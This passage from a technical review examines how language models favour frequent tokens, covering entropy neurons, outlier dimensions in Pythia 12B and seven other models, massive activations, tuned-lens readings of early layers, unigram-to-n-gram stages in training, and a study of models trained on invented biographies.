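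A more basic reason to expect a small effect is that Tighidet's group always took the model's top choice, which pure flattening never changes. The changes in answers must therefore come from the neurons' other effects, such as their small direct effect on the logits or, in GPT-2, the growing influence of the normalization's bias. The experiment tests these other effects more than it tests flattening. Measuring the probabilities of the copied and stored answers, instead of only the top choice, would separate the two.

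Researchers also disagree on which neurons count as entropy neurons. Stolfo's group used 12 directions as the null space of GPT-2 Small, while Tighidet's group used 40. Entropy neurons first drew attention for their large weights, but the neurons that Tighidet's group selected in Llama 3 8B had smaller weights than most. Du's group required large weights in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, so the two studies may describe different neurons.

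### What flattening does to the text

Pure flattening doesn't change the most probable token, and this limits what entropy neurons can do about false statements. If software always picks that token, the model makes the same false claim, though it assigns the claim a lower probability. If the software samples instead, flattening makes the text more varied, but it doesn't make the model more likely to know the answer. In the birthplace example, the chance of writing something other than "Lima" rises from 27% to 45%, and part of the increase goes to "the" and "of".

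A model could still express its doubts in words. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites entropy neurons as a hedging mechanism and discusses an account in which stated confidence is a readout of the model's token probabilities. But an entropy neuron in the last layer changes the probabilities after all the other layers have run, and later positions receive the chosen token but not the probabilities. A model that says it is unsure in the next sentence has to get that information from earlier layers or work it out again from the text.

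## Outlier dimensions in Pythia 12B and seven other models

Token frequency neurons and entropy neurons act more strongly at some positions than at others. A model can also favour common tokens by the same amount at every position. If a few coordinates of its final vector are large on almost every input, and common tokens have matching weights in the unembedding matrix, those tokens start with higher logits. The model then predicts them whenever the context offers little evidence for anything else. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) found this arrangement in five of the eight models they tested. They reported it in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, published as *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*.

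### What counts as an outlier dimension

Macocco's group took 50,000 passages of 101 words from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each model read the first 100 words of a passage and predicted the first token of the last word. The researchers recorded the vector that the unembedding matrix multiplies, ranked all its entries across all passages by absolute value, and called the top 1% extreme. An outlier dimension is a coordinate whose median value is extreme, so its value is extreme on at least half of the passages.

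The top 1% of entries could fall in different coordinates each time, but in Pythia 12B they tend to fall in the same ones. The 36 outlier dimensions make up 0.7% of the model's 5,120 coordinates but, by definition, contain at least 35% of the extreme values. On average, their entries are 9.8 standard deviations above the mean absolute value.

### Removing them, and keeping only them

The researchers first set only the outlier dimensions of the final vector to zero. Then they kept those dimensions and set all the others to zero.

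| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy without them | Accuracy with only them | Distinct tokens predicted, full model | Without them | With only them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% | 7,504 | 11,116 | 195 |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 1.7% | 6,334 | 7,098 | 712 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% | 8,034 | 12,030 | 150 |
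| OLMo 2 13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% | 8,317 | 13,320 | 655 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% | 8,171 | 11,233 | 710 |
| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% | 7,911 | 9,026 | 85 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% | 8,229 | 8,539 | 79 |
| StableLM 2 12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% | 8,029 | 1,821 | 96 |

Without its outlier dimensions, Pythia 12B was less accurate and its top choices were more varied. The median penalty for the correct token rose from 1.9 to 2.8 nats. Setting the same number of randomly chosen dimensions to zero never changed any model's accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points.

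With only its outlier dimensions left, Pythia 12B predicted "the" for 15,272 passages and "a" for 5,015, together about 41% of the passages. Its accuracy was only 4.7%, but with 36 random dimensions left instead, it scored below 0.1% and produced about 7,250 different tokens. Guessing common words does better because "the" or "a" is the correct answer in 7.5% of the passages.

The outlier dimensions only roughly reproduce the unigram distribution. Using only these dimensions, Pythia 12B also predicted "D" 1,716 times, and Mistral 7B predicted "un" 1,531 times. Llama 3 8B most often predicted "in", the comma and the opening bracket. Counts of top predictions also give little information about the rest of the distribution.

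Macocco's group also compared how often each model picked a token with how common the token is in WikiText, across the whole range of frequencies. When one token was ten times as common as another, the full Pythia 12B picked it about 22 times as often (a slope of 1.35 on a log-log plot). Without the outlier dimensions, the model picked it about 5.5 times as often (a slope of 0.74). Removing these dimensions lowered the slope in seven of the eight models. A slope above 1 in the full model doesn't show that its probabilities are wrong, since always picking the most likely token over-represents common tokens even in a calibrated model.

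### How context outweighs the push

A token's logit is a sum over coordinates, so one can split it into the part from the outlier dimensions and the part from all the others:

logit of t = Σ (outlier dimensions) cᵢuₜᵢ + Σ (other dimensions) cᵢuₜᵢ

Here cᵢ is the value of coordinate i in the final vector, and uₜᵢ is token t's weight for that coordinate in the unembedding matrix. When Pythia 12B predicts a token that its 36 outlier dimensions favour, those dimensions add about 5 to the token's logit, which is comparable to what the other 5,084 dimensions add together.

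The model must still be able to predict rarer words. When a common word would be inappropriate, the outlier dimensions might reverse their effect and lower the logit of "the", or they might keep raising it while the other coordinates raise the right word's logit by more. To find out, Macocco's group looked at tokens that a model predicts equally often with and without its outlier dimensions, such as "States" in Pythia 12B.

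In the passages where the model predicted "States", the outlier dimensions still added about 5 to the logit of "the", and only a little to that of "States". The model predicted "States" because the other coordinates added more to its logit than the outlier dimensions added to that of "the". The same was true of the other tokens of this kind in Pythia 12B, and of the four other models in which outlier dimensions favour common tokens. In OLMo 2 13B, the outlier dimensions lower all these logits, but they lower those of common tokens least. This also favours common tokens, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits.

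The consequence is easiest to see with two tokens and invented numbers. Suppose the outlier dimensions always add 5 to "the" and 1 to "States", and the other coordinates add nothing to "the" and a varying amount to "States". As an illustration:

| Added to "States" by the context | Total logit of "the" | Total logit of "States" | Probability of "the" | Probability of "the" without the constant push |
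|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 10 | 0.7% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 50% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 95% | 27% |
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 98% | 50% |

The outlier dimensions give "the" an advantage of 4 in every row of the table. This advantage decides the outcome only in the last two rows, because the evidence for "States" is weak there. So a model doesn't need a unit that detects uncertainty to fall back on frequent tokens when it is uncertain. Removing the advantage makes predictions more varied because weak evidence is then enough for the model to predict a rare word.

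A constant push can even be the correct solution. By Bayes' rule,

log P(token given context) = log P(token) + log [P(context given token) / P(context)]

The first term on the right is the token's log frequency, which is the same in every context. If the outlier dimensions supplied this term and the other coordinates supplied the second, the prediction would be exactly right however strong the evidence was. In the illustration, an advantage of 4 for "the" is correct if it is about 55 times as common as "States". Meister's group separated the same two terms when they initialized an output bias with log frequencies.

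This could also explain why Stolfo and colleagues found that less confident predictions in Pythia 410M were closer to the unigram distribution. If the push toward frequent tokens is constant, predictions approach that distribution as the evidence weakens, even if no neuron changes its activity.

A push toward "the" does not by itself explain why a model would name a common city when it doesn't know someone's birthplace. The other dimensions have already ruled out "the" in that context, and the outlier dimensions matter only if they also favour common city names over rare ones. Macocco's group did not compare names in this way. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025), a related study by some of the same researchers, suggests that frequency and context work together. It reports that the tokens that are close candidates in a disproportionate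 number of contexts are frequent ones, but that the context affects which frequent tokens these are.

### How constant is the push?

Macocco's group conclude that outlier dimensions act "like a constant term", which their results show is only approximately true. With only its 36 outlier coordinates kept, Pythia 12B produced 195 different top tokens across the passages. It would have produced the same one every time if those coordinates had the same values on every passage. The values of some outlier coordinates also correlated with the frequency of the token the model then predicted, a correlation that was rare among ordinary coordinates.

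They also sorted passages by the predicted token rather than by the model's uncertainty. A model is often confident when it predicts "States", for example after "United", so finding the usual push toward "the" in such passages is indirect evidence that the push does not depend on uncertainty. A direct test would plot the outlier dimensions' contribution to the logit of "the" against the entropy the model would have without that contribution. Using the model's actual entropy would mix up cause and effect, because the push changes that entropy.

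Another useful test would be to fix each outlier dimension at its average value. If predictions barely changed, constants could replace them. Macocco's group reports only the results of setting the dimensions to zero, which removes both the average and any variation around it.

### Massive activations and residual sinks

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, ran both tests on a different kind of extreme value. A massive activation is an entry of the residual stream that exceeds 100 and is at least around 1,000 times the median entry. In LLaMA2 7B, a short text has at most four of them, in coordinates 1415 and 2533 at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Setting these four values to zero in layer 2, where they first appear, made the model's perplexity on WikiText infinite. Setting them to their averages left it unchanged at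 5.47.

Massive activations are also constants, but they serve a different function from outlier dimensions. An outlier dimension is large at most positions in the last layer and acts directly on the logits, whereas massive activations occur at very few positions, mostly in the middle layers, and act through attention. An attention head has to distribute a fixed total of attention over the text, even when no token has useful information for it. Massive activations mark a token that can receive this attention while adding little to the head's output. In *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that in LLaMA2 7B, the normalization before each attention block turns such a token into a nearly fixed vector, which the value weights then shrink almost to zero.

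The two kinds of extreme value also arise differently. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* traces massive activations to a few early feed-forward blocks. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a single coordinate of the input to such a block controls whether massive activations appear. Macocco's group found none in the last layer of any of their models.

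Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) offer a rival account in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*. They use the term residual sinks for coordinates that, like outlier dimensions, are large at most positions, and argue that these mainly shrink the other coordinates through the normalization, as entropy neurons do. In one of their models, coordinate 304 was large on all tokens, but the normalization then multiplied it by as little as 0.004, so it affected the size of the other coordinates while contributing almost nothing itself.

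This explanation does not fit the outlier dimensions in Pythia 12B or Qwen 2.5 14B. Macocco's group sets these coordinates to zero after the rescaling and computes logits directly from the resulting vector, so the ablation cannot undo the rescaling. The loss of accuracy must come from removing what the coordinates add to the logits. The same coordinate could still rescale the others in earlier layers and favour common tokens in the last. The categories overlap in some cases. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, Qiu and colleagues found that coordinate 1423 is large on most tokens and also has a massive activation on the first token.

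### Where the large values come from

Macocco's group looked for weights that could produce such steady values. They split the output matrix of the last feed-forward block, which contains the output weights of all its neurons, into perpendicular directions ordered by strength. They then noted the coordinates in which each direction had an unusually large value. In Pythia 12B, 4 of the 7 such coordinates in the strongest direction were outlier dimensions, as were 25 of the 43 in the second strongest. Chance alone would produce fewer than one in each, on average.

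The final normalization also appears to contribute. Of the 52 coordinates with unusually large or small gains, 16 were outlier dimensions, and so were 20 of the 39 with extreme biases. In GPT-2 Small, the final normalization's bias stores much of the word frequency information. In Llama 3 8B and OPT 13B, only the feed-forward block appeared to contribute. These overlaps suggest where the large values come from, but the researchers did not change the weights to confirm it.

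The training algorithm may explain why the signal is concentrated in single coordinates. Caples trained a 12-million-parameter model on simple stories twice, once with Adam, the usual algorithm for language models, and once with an older one, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately, while SGD treats all directions alike. Caples measured excess kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve and high when a few values are extreme. It quickly passed 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with SGD, even though both models reached the same loss, which took SGD about 16 times as many steps. A model trained without Adam might still store word frequency along a direction, but that direction would have no reason to align with a few coordinates.

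Saved versions of Pythia 12B show when the outlier dimensions appeared:

| Training step | Outlier dimensions | Of these, still outliers at the end | Accuracy | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0 | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| 2,000 | 7 | 3 | 26.4% | 26.5% |
| 3,000 | 22 | 7 | 29.6% | 29.4% |
| 4,000 | 38 | 11 | 31.1% | 30.7% |
| 16,000 | 22 | 9 | 37.6% | 34.3% |
| 64,000 | 21 | 18 | 41.1% | 35.7% |
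| 143,000 | 36 | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% |

At step 500 the model already predicted "the", "and" and "of" too often, but it had only one outlier dimension, and removing it made no difference to accuracy. The model therefore preferred common tokens before outlier dimensions became responsible for that preference. Macocco's group suggests that this change let the model use its other dimensions mainly for context. The timing is compatible with that, but accuracy would have risen during training anyway.

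The number of outlier dimensions and which dimensions they were both changed well into training. The number fell from 38 at step 4,000 to 21 at step 64,000, then rose to 36, and only 11 of the original 38 were still outliers at the end. The outliers also became more important. Removing them lowered accuracy by 0.4 points at step 4,000 and by 8.7 points at the end. In larry-dial's much smaller model, by contrast, coordinate 275 became the main store of word frequency within 600 steps.

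### OPT, Gemma and StableLM

Three of the eight models do not fit the pattern. Two of them, OPT 13B and Gemma 2 9B, have only four and six outlier dimensions, and removing these hardly affects accuracy. The dimensions' contributions to the logits of the tokens they favour add up to almost zero. With only its outlier dimensions left, OPT 13B made nearly uniform predictions. The median penalty for the correct token was 10.5 nats, compared with 10.8 for a uniform guess over the vocabulary. The model still picked "I" for 46,181 of the 50,000 passages, because a tiny advantage was enough to make "I" the top choice.

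Macocco's group suggests that the outlier dimensions in OPT 13B and Gemma 2 9B may function more like massive activations. These are also the only two of the eight models that use the same matrix to embed tokens and to predict them. Sharing the matrix could make it harder to reserve a few dimensions for output frequency, since changing a token's output weights also changes its input vector. Two models are weak evidence for this explanation, but training matched pairs of models with and without a shared matrix would test it.

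Removing the 23 outlier dimensions from StableLM 2 12B cut accuracy from 49.4% to 30.2%, more than in any other model, but the number of distinct tokens fell from 8,029 to 1,821. Its predictions also became more skewed toward common tokens, with the log-log slope rising from 1.27 to 1.72. Unusually, the outlier dimensions in this model seem to make common tokens less likely. Which tokens outlier dimensions make more likely depends on the unembedding matrix as well as on the dimensions' large values.

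### The opposite result in BERT

Researchers first described outlier dimensions in BERT, a model that fills in blanked-out words. *BERT Busters* reported that disabling a few coordinates, which involve less than 0.0001% of a model's parameters, disrupts its performance. *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) replicated this in BERT base, where the coordinates are 308 and 381. Disabling both lowered accuracy from 84.5% to 58.4% on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, while disabling two random coordinates had no effect.

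They then blanked out 15% of the tokens in 200,000 Wikipedia sentences and compared BERT's guesses with and without the two coordinates. Without those coordinates, BERT predicted common tokens more often and rare ones less often. RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, behaved similarly. In Pythia 12B, removing outlier dimensions had the opposite effect.

Macocco's group points to differences in the type of model and in how the two studies define outliers. Puccetti and colleagues chose coordinates with unusually large normalization weights across the layers and kept only those whose removal did at least five times as much damage as usual. They also disabled these coordinates in all 12 layers, while Macocco's group changed only the last vector before the unembedding matrix.

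That last difference may be enough to explain the conflict. BERT's attention heads normally attend heavily to punctuation and to the markers at the start and end of a text. Removing the two coordinates throughout the model eliminated this pattern in the example that Puccetti's group plotted. A model that can no longer use its context properly has less evidence for rare words, so it should fall back on common ones. Kobayashi's group found that BERT's prediction head has a separate normalization whose bias stores word frequency. The ablation left that bias in place, so BERT could still favor common words. On this reading, BERT fell back on them because the ablation had weakened its evidence from context. Disabling coordinates 308 and 381 only after the last layer would test this.

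Puccetti and colleagues linked BERT's outliers to the frequency of its input tokens. The size of coordinate 381 correlated most with the input token's frequency in layers 4 to 6, where removing the coordinate also did the most harm. To test whether frequency causes the outliers, they trained three smaller BERT models from scratch. For one, they replaced many occurrences of common tokens in the training text with random rare ones. Removing that model's most important outlier lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points, compared with 12.7 and 31.8 in the other two. The altered text also made the model worse overall, with an accuracy of 76.8% against more than 79% for the others, and the researchers acknowledge that this could explain part of the difference.

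### One mechanism or two?

Outlier dimensions and token frequency neurons could be parts of the same mechanism. In Pythia 12B, the strongest directions in the output weights of the last-layer neurons have many of their largest values in outlier dimensions. Token frequency neurons may therefore raise or lower the same coordinates that supply the constant push toward common tokens. Neuron 23.417, whose weights lower common tokens, could then correct a push that is too strong in some contexts. Macocco and colleagues leave the question open. The two studies share no model, although both used Pythia models.

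The simplest check is to find the outlier dimensions in Pythia 410M and calculate what share of each token frequency neuron's output weights lies in them. The whole layer may write heavily to these dimensions, so random neurons from the same layer would provide a baseline. A large share would not prove that the neuron's effect on common tokens comes from these dimensions.

An ablation could settle that by fixing the neuron at its average activation, as Stolfo and colleagues did, but restoring the outlier dimensions of the normalized final vector instead of the logits along the frequency direction. If the neuron's effect on common tokens disappears, the neuron works through the outlier dimensions. If the effect survives, and restoring equally many random coordinates changes it just as little, Pythia has at least two separate ways of favouring or suppressing common tokens. Running the test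 separately on confident and uncertain predictions would also show whether the neurons adjust the push toward common tokens when evidence is weak.

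## Frequent tokens as first guesses in early layers and early training

Common tokens dominate a language model's predictions in its first layers, before attention has gathered much of the context, and in its first training steps, before the model has learned how words follow one another. The evidence from training is strong because researchers can save an unfinished model and read its predictions directly. The evidence from early layers is weaker because those layers don't produce predictions of their own. Researchers extract predictions with a separately trained component, which could itself be the source of the common tokens.

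### The tuned lens

The residual stream has the same number of entries after every layer, so researchers can pass the vector from any layer straight to the final normalization and the unembedding matrix. This method, the logit lens, assumes that all layers use the same coordinates, but often they don't. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that in the open models BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often the current input token in more than half of the layers. At most layers of GPT-Neo 2.7B, another open model, the lens's average token probabilities had a KL divergence of 4 to 5 bits from the model's actual averages.

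Their replacement, the tuned lens, first corrects the vector h from a given layer:

corrected vector = A h + b

Each layer has its own matrix A and constant vector b. The corrected vector then goes through the model's usual final normalization and unembedding matrix. Training keeps the model fixed and adjusts only A and b to minimize the KL divergence between the model's final prediction and the probe's. The probe's prediction is therefore roughly the closest match to the final output that can be computed from that layer with a matrix and a constant vector.

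### Common tokens in the first layer

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied tuned lenses to GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They cut Wikipedia passages at random points and recorded the lens's top prediction for the next token at every layer. The ten most common tokens make up 23% to 25% of Wikipedia's text, depending on the model's tokenizer.

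In Pythia 6.9B, these ten tokens made up more than 75% of the top guesses at the first layer but only about a third of the final predictions. Tokens outside the 1,000 most common made up 35% to 40% of the text but only about 10% of early guesses. By the last layer, the model had replaced about 80% of the first-layer guesses that came from the top ten. The other three models showed similar trends. Gupta's group calls this pattern "guess-then-refine". Early layers guess tokens that are common in general, and later layers replace most of them with tokens that fit the context.

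The figures of 75% and one third count top choices, which can change a lot while average probabilities stay the same. Suppose "the" makes up 5% of a text and no other token is as common. A model that predicts every token at its overall frequency gives "the" 5% at every position and always ranks it first. A better-informed model might give it 50% at a tenth of the positions and nothing elsewhere. The average is still 5%, but "the" now ranks first at no more than a tenth of the positions. The first layer can therefore rank common tokens first far more often than the final output does, without giving them more probability on average.

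The 80% is also less striking than it looks, because any early guess that makes little use of the context can be expected to be overturned often. The ten tokens together account for only about a third of Pythia's final predictions, so always guessing the same one of them would be wrong about the final prediction at least two thirds of the time.

### What the probe learns from an uninformative layer

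If a layer's vector contained nothing useful about the next token, the probe could do no better than give the same prediction at every position. The best such prediction is the average of the model's final predictions, for the same reason that the unigram distribution is the best guess without context. For a calibrated model, that average is the unigram distribution.

The constant b alone can produce this prediction. In both GPT-2 and larry-dial's small model, a single final vector can reproduce the unigram distribution almost exactly. If A is zero and b is such a vector, the probe's top guess is always the most common token, whatever the layer contains. So when the probe predicts common tokens at the first layer, the layer may have written a frequency-based prediction into the residual stream, or it may contain so little usable information that the probe defaults to overall token frequencies.

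Gupta's group offered three arguments that the probe was not responsible. They first compared each token's average probability at several layers with its average in the final output. The tuned lens matched the final averages closely, even in early layers, so it did not give common tokens extra probability. But training rewards a probe for matching those averages at every layer, and Belrose and colleagues even use this match as their test for an unbiased probe. The match shows that training worked, but not whether the frequencies came from the layer or from b.

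Their second argument is that a bias in the probe would appear at every layer, since each layer's probe is trained on the same objective, but common tokens dominate only the early layers. This rules out a fixed preference for common tokens, but not a probe that falls back on average frequencies only where the layer has no better information. Such a probe would produce the pattern they found.

In the third and most direct check, they retrained the probe for Pythia 6.9B after reducing the contribution of "the" to the training loss by a factor of 1,000, to about that of a much rarer token. "The" was still the second most frequent top guess in the early layers. This is evidence against the idea that "the" ranks so high only because it is so common in the probe's training data. However, the probe has to use the model's own unembedding matrix, so it cannot set the logit of "the" independently.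 Cho and colleagues found that this matrix arranges tokens largely by frequency in a smaller Pythia model, so a probe that learns to raise the logits of "of", "and" and the comma would probably raise the logit of "the" as well. Reducing the contribution of all the common tokens together would be a harder test.

When Gupta's group used the untrained logit lens instead, tokens outside the 1,000 most common dominated the early layers. They attribute this to the lens's failure to decode early layers and to the large number of rare tokens. That explanation is reasonable given the lens's known faults, but the early preference for common tokens still appears only with a probe fitted to the final output.

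*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a newer method, the Jacobian lens, that avoids that kind of fitting. It multiplies a layer's vector by the average effect that small changes at that layer have on the final vectors, measured over 1,000 prompts, and has no added constant that could store token frequencies. In Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, its results for roughly the first third of the layers were noisy and mostly uninterpretable. This is consistent with the tuned lens's clear early guesses coming partly from its training, but the comparison is loose because the models differ and the Jacobian lens also measures effects on later tokens.

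Shuffling the probe's training pairs would separate the two explanations. A probe trained on first-layer vectors paired with final predictions from unrelated positions could learn only the average of those predictions. Any difference between its guesses and the ordinary probe's would come from information in the layer.

### Frequency or the previous word?

The first layer has information about at least the current token, and the best prediction from that token alone is a bigram prediction, based on how often each token follows the current one. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for the parts of GPT-2 and Pythia models that make such predictions. They trained a mask that sets most of a model's weights to zero and keeps those that best reproduce bigram probabilities. In Pythia 1B, keeping 0.17% of the weights outside the embedding matrices was enough for the model's penalties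 on individual tokens to have a correlation of 0.96 with the bigram model's. The largest share of these weights was in the first feed-forward block.

Searching over masks is also a kind of fitting, and it found weaker versions of these subnetworks even in untrained models. The ablations are better evidence, because removing the bigram weights from a fully trained model greatly increased its loss, while removing the same number of random weights from the same parts of the network had almost no effect.

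The first layer appears to carry more than token frequency, but its top guesses could still be mostly common tokens, because a comma or "of" is the most likely token after many nouns. Gupta's group did not report how often a simple bigram model's top choice is one of the ten most common tokens. If that share is close to 75%, the first-layer guesses in Pythia 6.9B may reflect the previous word more than a fallback on overall frequency.

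### What the causal experiments test

The tuned lens has some causal support, but mostly in later layers. Belrose and colleagues found the directions in layer 18 of Pythia 410M that most affected the lens's output and erased each one from the model. Directions that affected the lens more also tended to affect the model's output more, with a rank correlation of 0.89. In Pythia 160M, they replaced the ten most important directions at each layer with values from other texts and checked whether the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction changed in the same way. The changes matched less closely in early layers, which matter most for the frequency claim.

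Gupta's group also ran an experiment without the probe. They took the vector at the answer position while a model was classifying the sentiment of a text, then inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. In Pythia 6.9B, the model still answered with a letter from A to D after an early-layer insertion, but answered "positive" or "negative" after a later one. The switch came at about the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the permitted answers at the top, although the two layers did not match in Llama 3 8B. The experiment supports the view that models settle on the kind of answer before choosing among the options. It does not test whether early layers favour common tokens, because it compares two sets of answer options.

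Separate "early exit" tests measured how often the probe's top guess at a given layer already matched the final output. Articles, prepositions and punctuation matched at earlier layers than nouns and verbs, and at layer 10 they were almost twice as likely to match. But if the early guess is "the" at most positions, it will match whenever the final output is "the", even if the model has not yet used the context. These tests also decode the layers with the tuned lens, so they are not independent evidence.

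None of these experiments changes a frequency signal in an early layer and measures the effect on the output. Such a signal may well exist, since neurons throughout larry-dial's small model pushed in the same direction along a coordinate that favours common tokens. Erasing the frequency direction from the first few layers of Pythia 6.9B would show whether later layers use it.

### From single tokens to longer sequences during training

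A partly trained model already makes predictions, so researchers can study training without a probe. Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, trained four networks from scratch, two of them transformers modelled on GPT-2 and BERT and two of them LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. They measured the KL divergence of the networks' predictions from the unigram distribution and from bigram probabilities at about 200 points during training. In all four networks, the predictions first approached the unigram distribution, then moved away from it toward the bigram probabilities, and later moved away from those too.

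Their learning curve for "lollipop" shows that the model is specifically learning token frequencies in the first stage. An untrained model gives every token about the same probability, which is too high for a rare word. As the LSTM learned token frequencies, its loss on "lollipop" rose before it fell. If the model had only been getting better at using context, the loss would not have risen first.

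The order fits larry-dial's account, in which models first learn what is true of every context. It also fits the behaviour of Pythia 12B, which favoured common tokens before its outlier dimensions emerged.

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, followed five small GPT-2 models through a million training steps each. Continuations of "This is" illustrate the stages:

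| Training step | Tokens of training text | Continuation of "This is" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Random tokens |
| 100 | 3.3 million | A long row of commas |
| 1,000 | 33 million | "a few of the first of the same of the world's the most" |
| 10,000 | 330 million | "a great way to make a difference in your life." |

At step 100, "the", the comma and the full stop made up 99.8% of the tokens the models wrote, far above their share of ordinary text. Much of the excess comes from sampling at a temperature of 0.3, which makes a token that is twice as probable as another about ten times as likely to be chosen. The predicted probabilities themselves were most similar to a unigram model's at around step 1,000. Their similarity to models based on sequences of two, three, four and five tokens peaked later, in that order.

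### Do the stages hold for other models?

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, tested this on 1,418 saved versions of models. These included Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on The Pile, and GPT-2 models trained on OpenWebText. They also trained small transformer, Mamba and RWKV models on identical OpenWebText data, with six random starting points for each architecture. Mamba and RWKV process text without a transformer's attention.

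They compared each model's log probabilities for about 78,000 words, in sentences that were not in the training data, with estimates from sequences of one to five words. The correlations peaked in the same order in every kind of model. From step 80 onward, the three small architectures' predictions correlated with one another at 0.93 or more. The stages are therefore unlikely to depend on attention or any other feature specific to transformers.

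Michaelov's group then predicted the models' log probabilities from a word's frequency, its five-word estimate and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words. The weight on frequency rose sharply at first, while the weight on the five-word estimate stayed near zero or dipped slightly below it. The weight on frequency then fell as the weight on the five-word estimate rose, and finally both levelled off. When frequency had its greatest weight, the three measures together explained 86% to 98% of the variation in the log probabilities. That share later fell, most in the largest models, but stayed above half.

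The order of the stages was more consistent than their timing. Larger Pythia models generally reached each stage earlier than smaller ones, but the larger GPT-2 model reached them later. The Mamba and RWKV models had at most 169 million parameters and trained for only 4,000 steps, so it is unknown whether large versions develop the same way.

Even at the end of training, word frequency kept some independent weight in the regression, and more of it in smaller models. Michaelov and colleagues interpret this as finished models predicting common words too often relative to their five-word probabilities. But a perfectly calibrated model could show the same leftover weight. Most five-word sequences are rare, so estimates based on counting them are noisy, and a good predictor would adjust those estimates toward overall frequency. The regression also pools all the words, so it can't show whether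 frequency matters more where a model is unsure.

### A default in a finished model

An early preference for common tokens is poor evidence about what the finished model writes when it lacks a fact. At step 100, a model has not yet learned what any context implies, but a finished model that lacks a fact can usually predict what kind of answer comes next. Its best prediction is therefore the answer prior, the distribution over answers of that kind, rather than the unigram distribution.

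The closest result in a fully trained model comes from Chang and Bergen's bigram ablations. When they removed the bigram weights, the model's text became incoherent and repeated a single frequent token. This suggests that a trained model keeps a preference for common tokens, which guides its predictions when other information is lost. But such extensive damage affects every prediction, including those the intact model was certain about, so it is a poor substitute for ordinary uncertainty.

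*On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (Kim, Yoo and Oh, 2025) found that uncertain and confident predictions develop in largely the same way across layers. They should develop differently if uncertain predictions are simply early guesses that later layers failed to replace. The study used tuned lenses on five models and 11 multiple-choice datasets, and treated wrong answers as the uncertain ones. The probability of the model's eventual answer jumped at about the same layers whether the answer was right or wrong, though it ended lower for wrong answers. Models tended to settle on wrong answers slightly later, but most of the correlations between being wrong and settling later were below 0.3.

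This counts against the idea that uncertainty leaves a model stuck at its first guess, at least for multiple-choice questions. But Kim's group compared only the probabilities of the answer labels, so a shift toward "the" or any other common token would not have shown up. A model can also be confident in a wrong answer. Sorting the Wikipedia passages that Gupta's group used by the entropy of the final prediction would give a more direct test. If the early default explains the fallback, then where the finished model is uncertain, its first-layer guesses of common tokens should match the final prediction more often than a bigram model's top choices would by chance.

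## Models asked about people they know nothing about

When a model lacks a fact, it may fall back on the answer prior, meaning how often each answer occurs for that type of question. Testing this requires knowing every fact in the training data, which is impossible with web text. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) therefore trained models on biographies of invented people. The models first learned the answer prior. Once they had learned facts about individuals, they became overconfident about people who weren't in the training data.

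### A training set of invented people

Each person has a unique three-part name and six attributes. The researchers drew the attributes at random, so a name gives no information about them: a birthplace and a current home from 800 cities, a university from 200, an employer from 500, a degree subject from 100 and a birth date from a span of two centuries. All cities are about equally common.

Each biography has one sentence per attribute, such as "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai," and the sentences are in random order. The researchers prepared 25 sentence patterns for each attribute. For each person, they used 20 in training and kept five for testing, so a model could not succeed by memorizing sentences. The name and the type of attribute always come before the value, so predicting the value tests only whether the model knows that fact.

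Zucchet's group mainly measures the attribute loss, which adds up the penalties on the tokens of each value and averages the totals over the six attributes. A model that knows the possible values but not who has which can do no better than predict the answer prior. Its loss is ln 800, or 6.7 nats, for a city, 4.6 for a degree subject and 11.2 for a birth date. The average over the six attributes is about 6.8 nats, which the group calls the "no knowledge" baseline.

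A model with no knowledge of individuals can reach this baseline only by predicting the answer prior itself.

### A plateau at the answer prior

The standard model was a transformer with 44 million parameters. It trained on biographies of 64,000 people for 16,000 steps, with 128 biographies per step, or about 32 per person. The attribute loss fell quickly to the baseline and stayed there, with accuracy close to zero. It fell further only later, as the model learned who had which attributes. The length of the plateau was almost proportional to the number of people. The same three phases appeared in models of up to 400 million parameters and in one that used recurrence instead of attention.

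During the plateau, the model has effectively learned nothing about any individual person, but it predicts the right kind of answer with the right frequencies. This is unusually clear evidence that a language model can learn an answer prior from ordinary next-token training.

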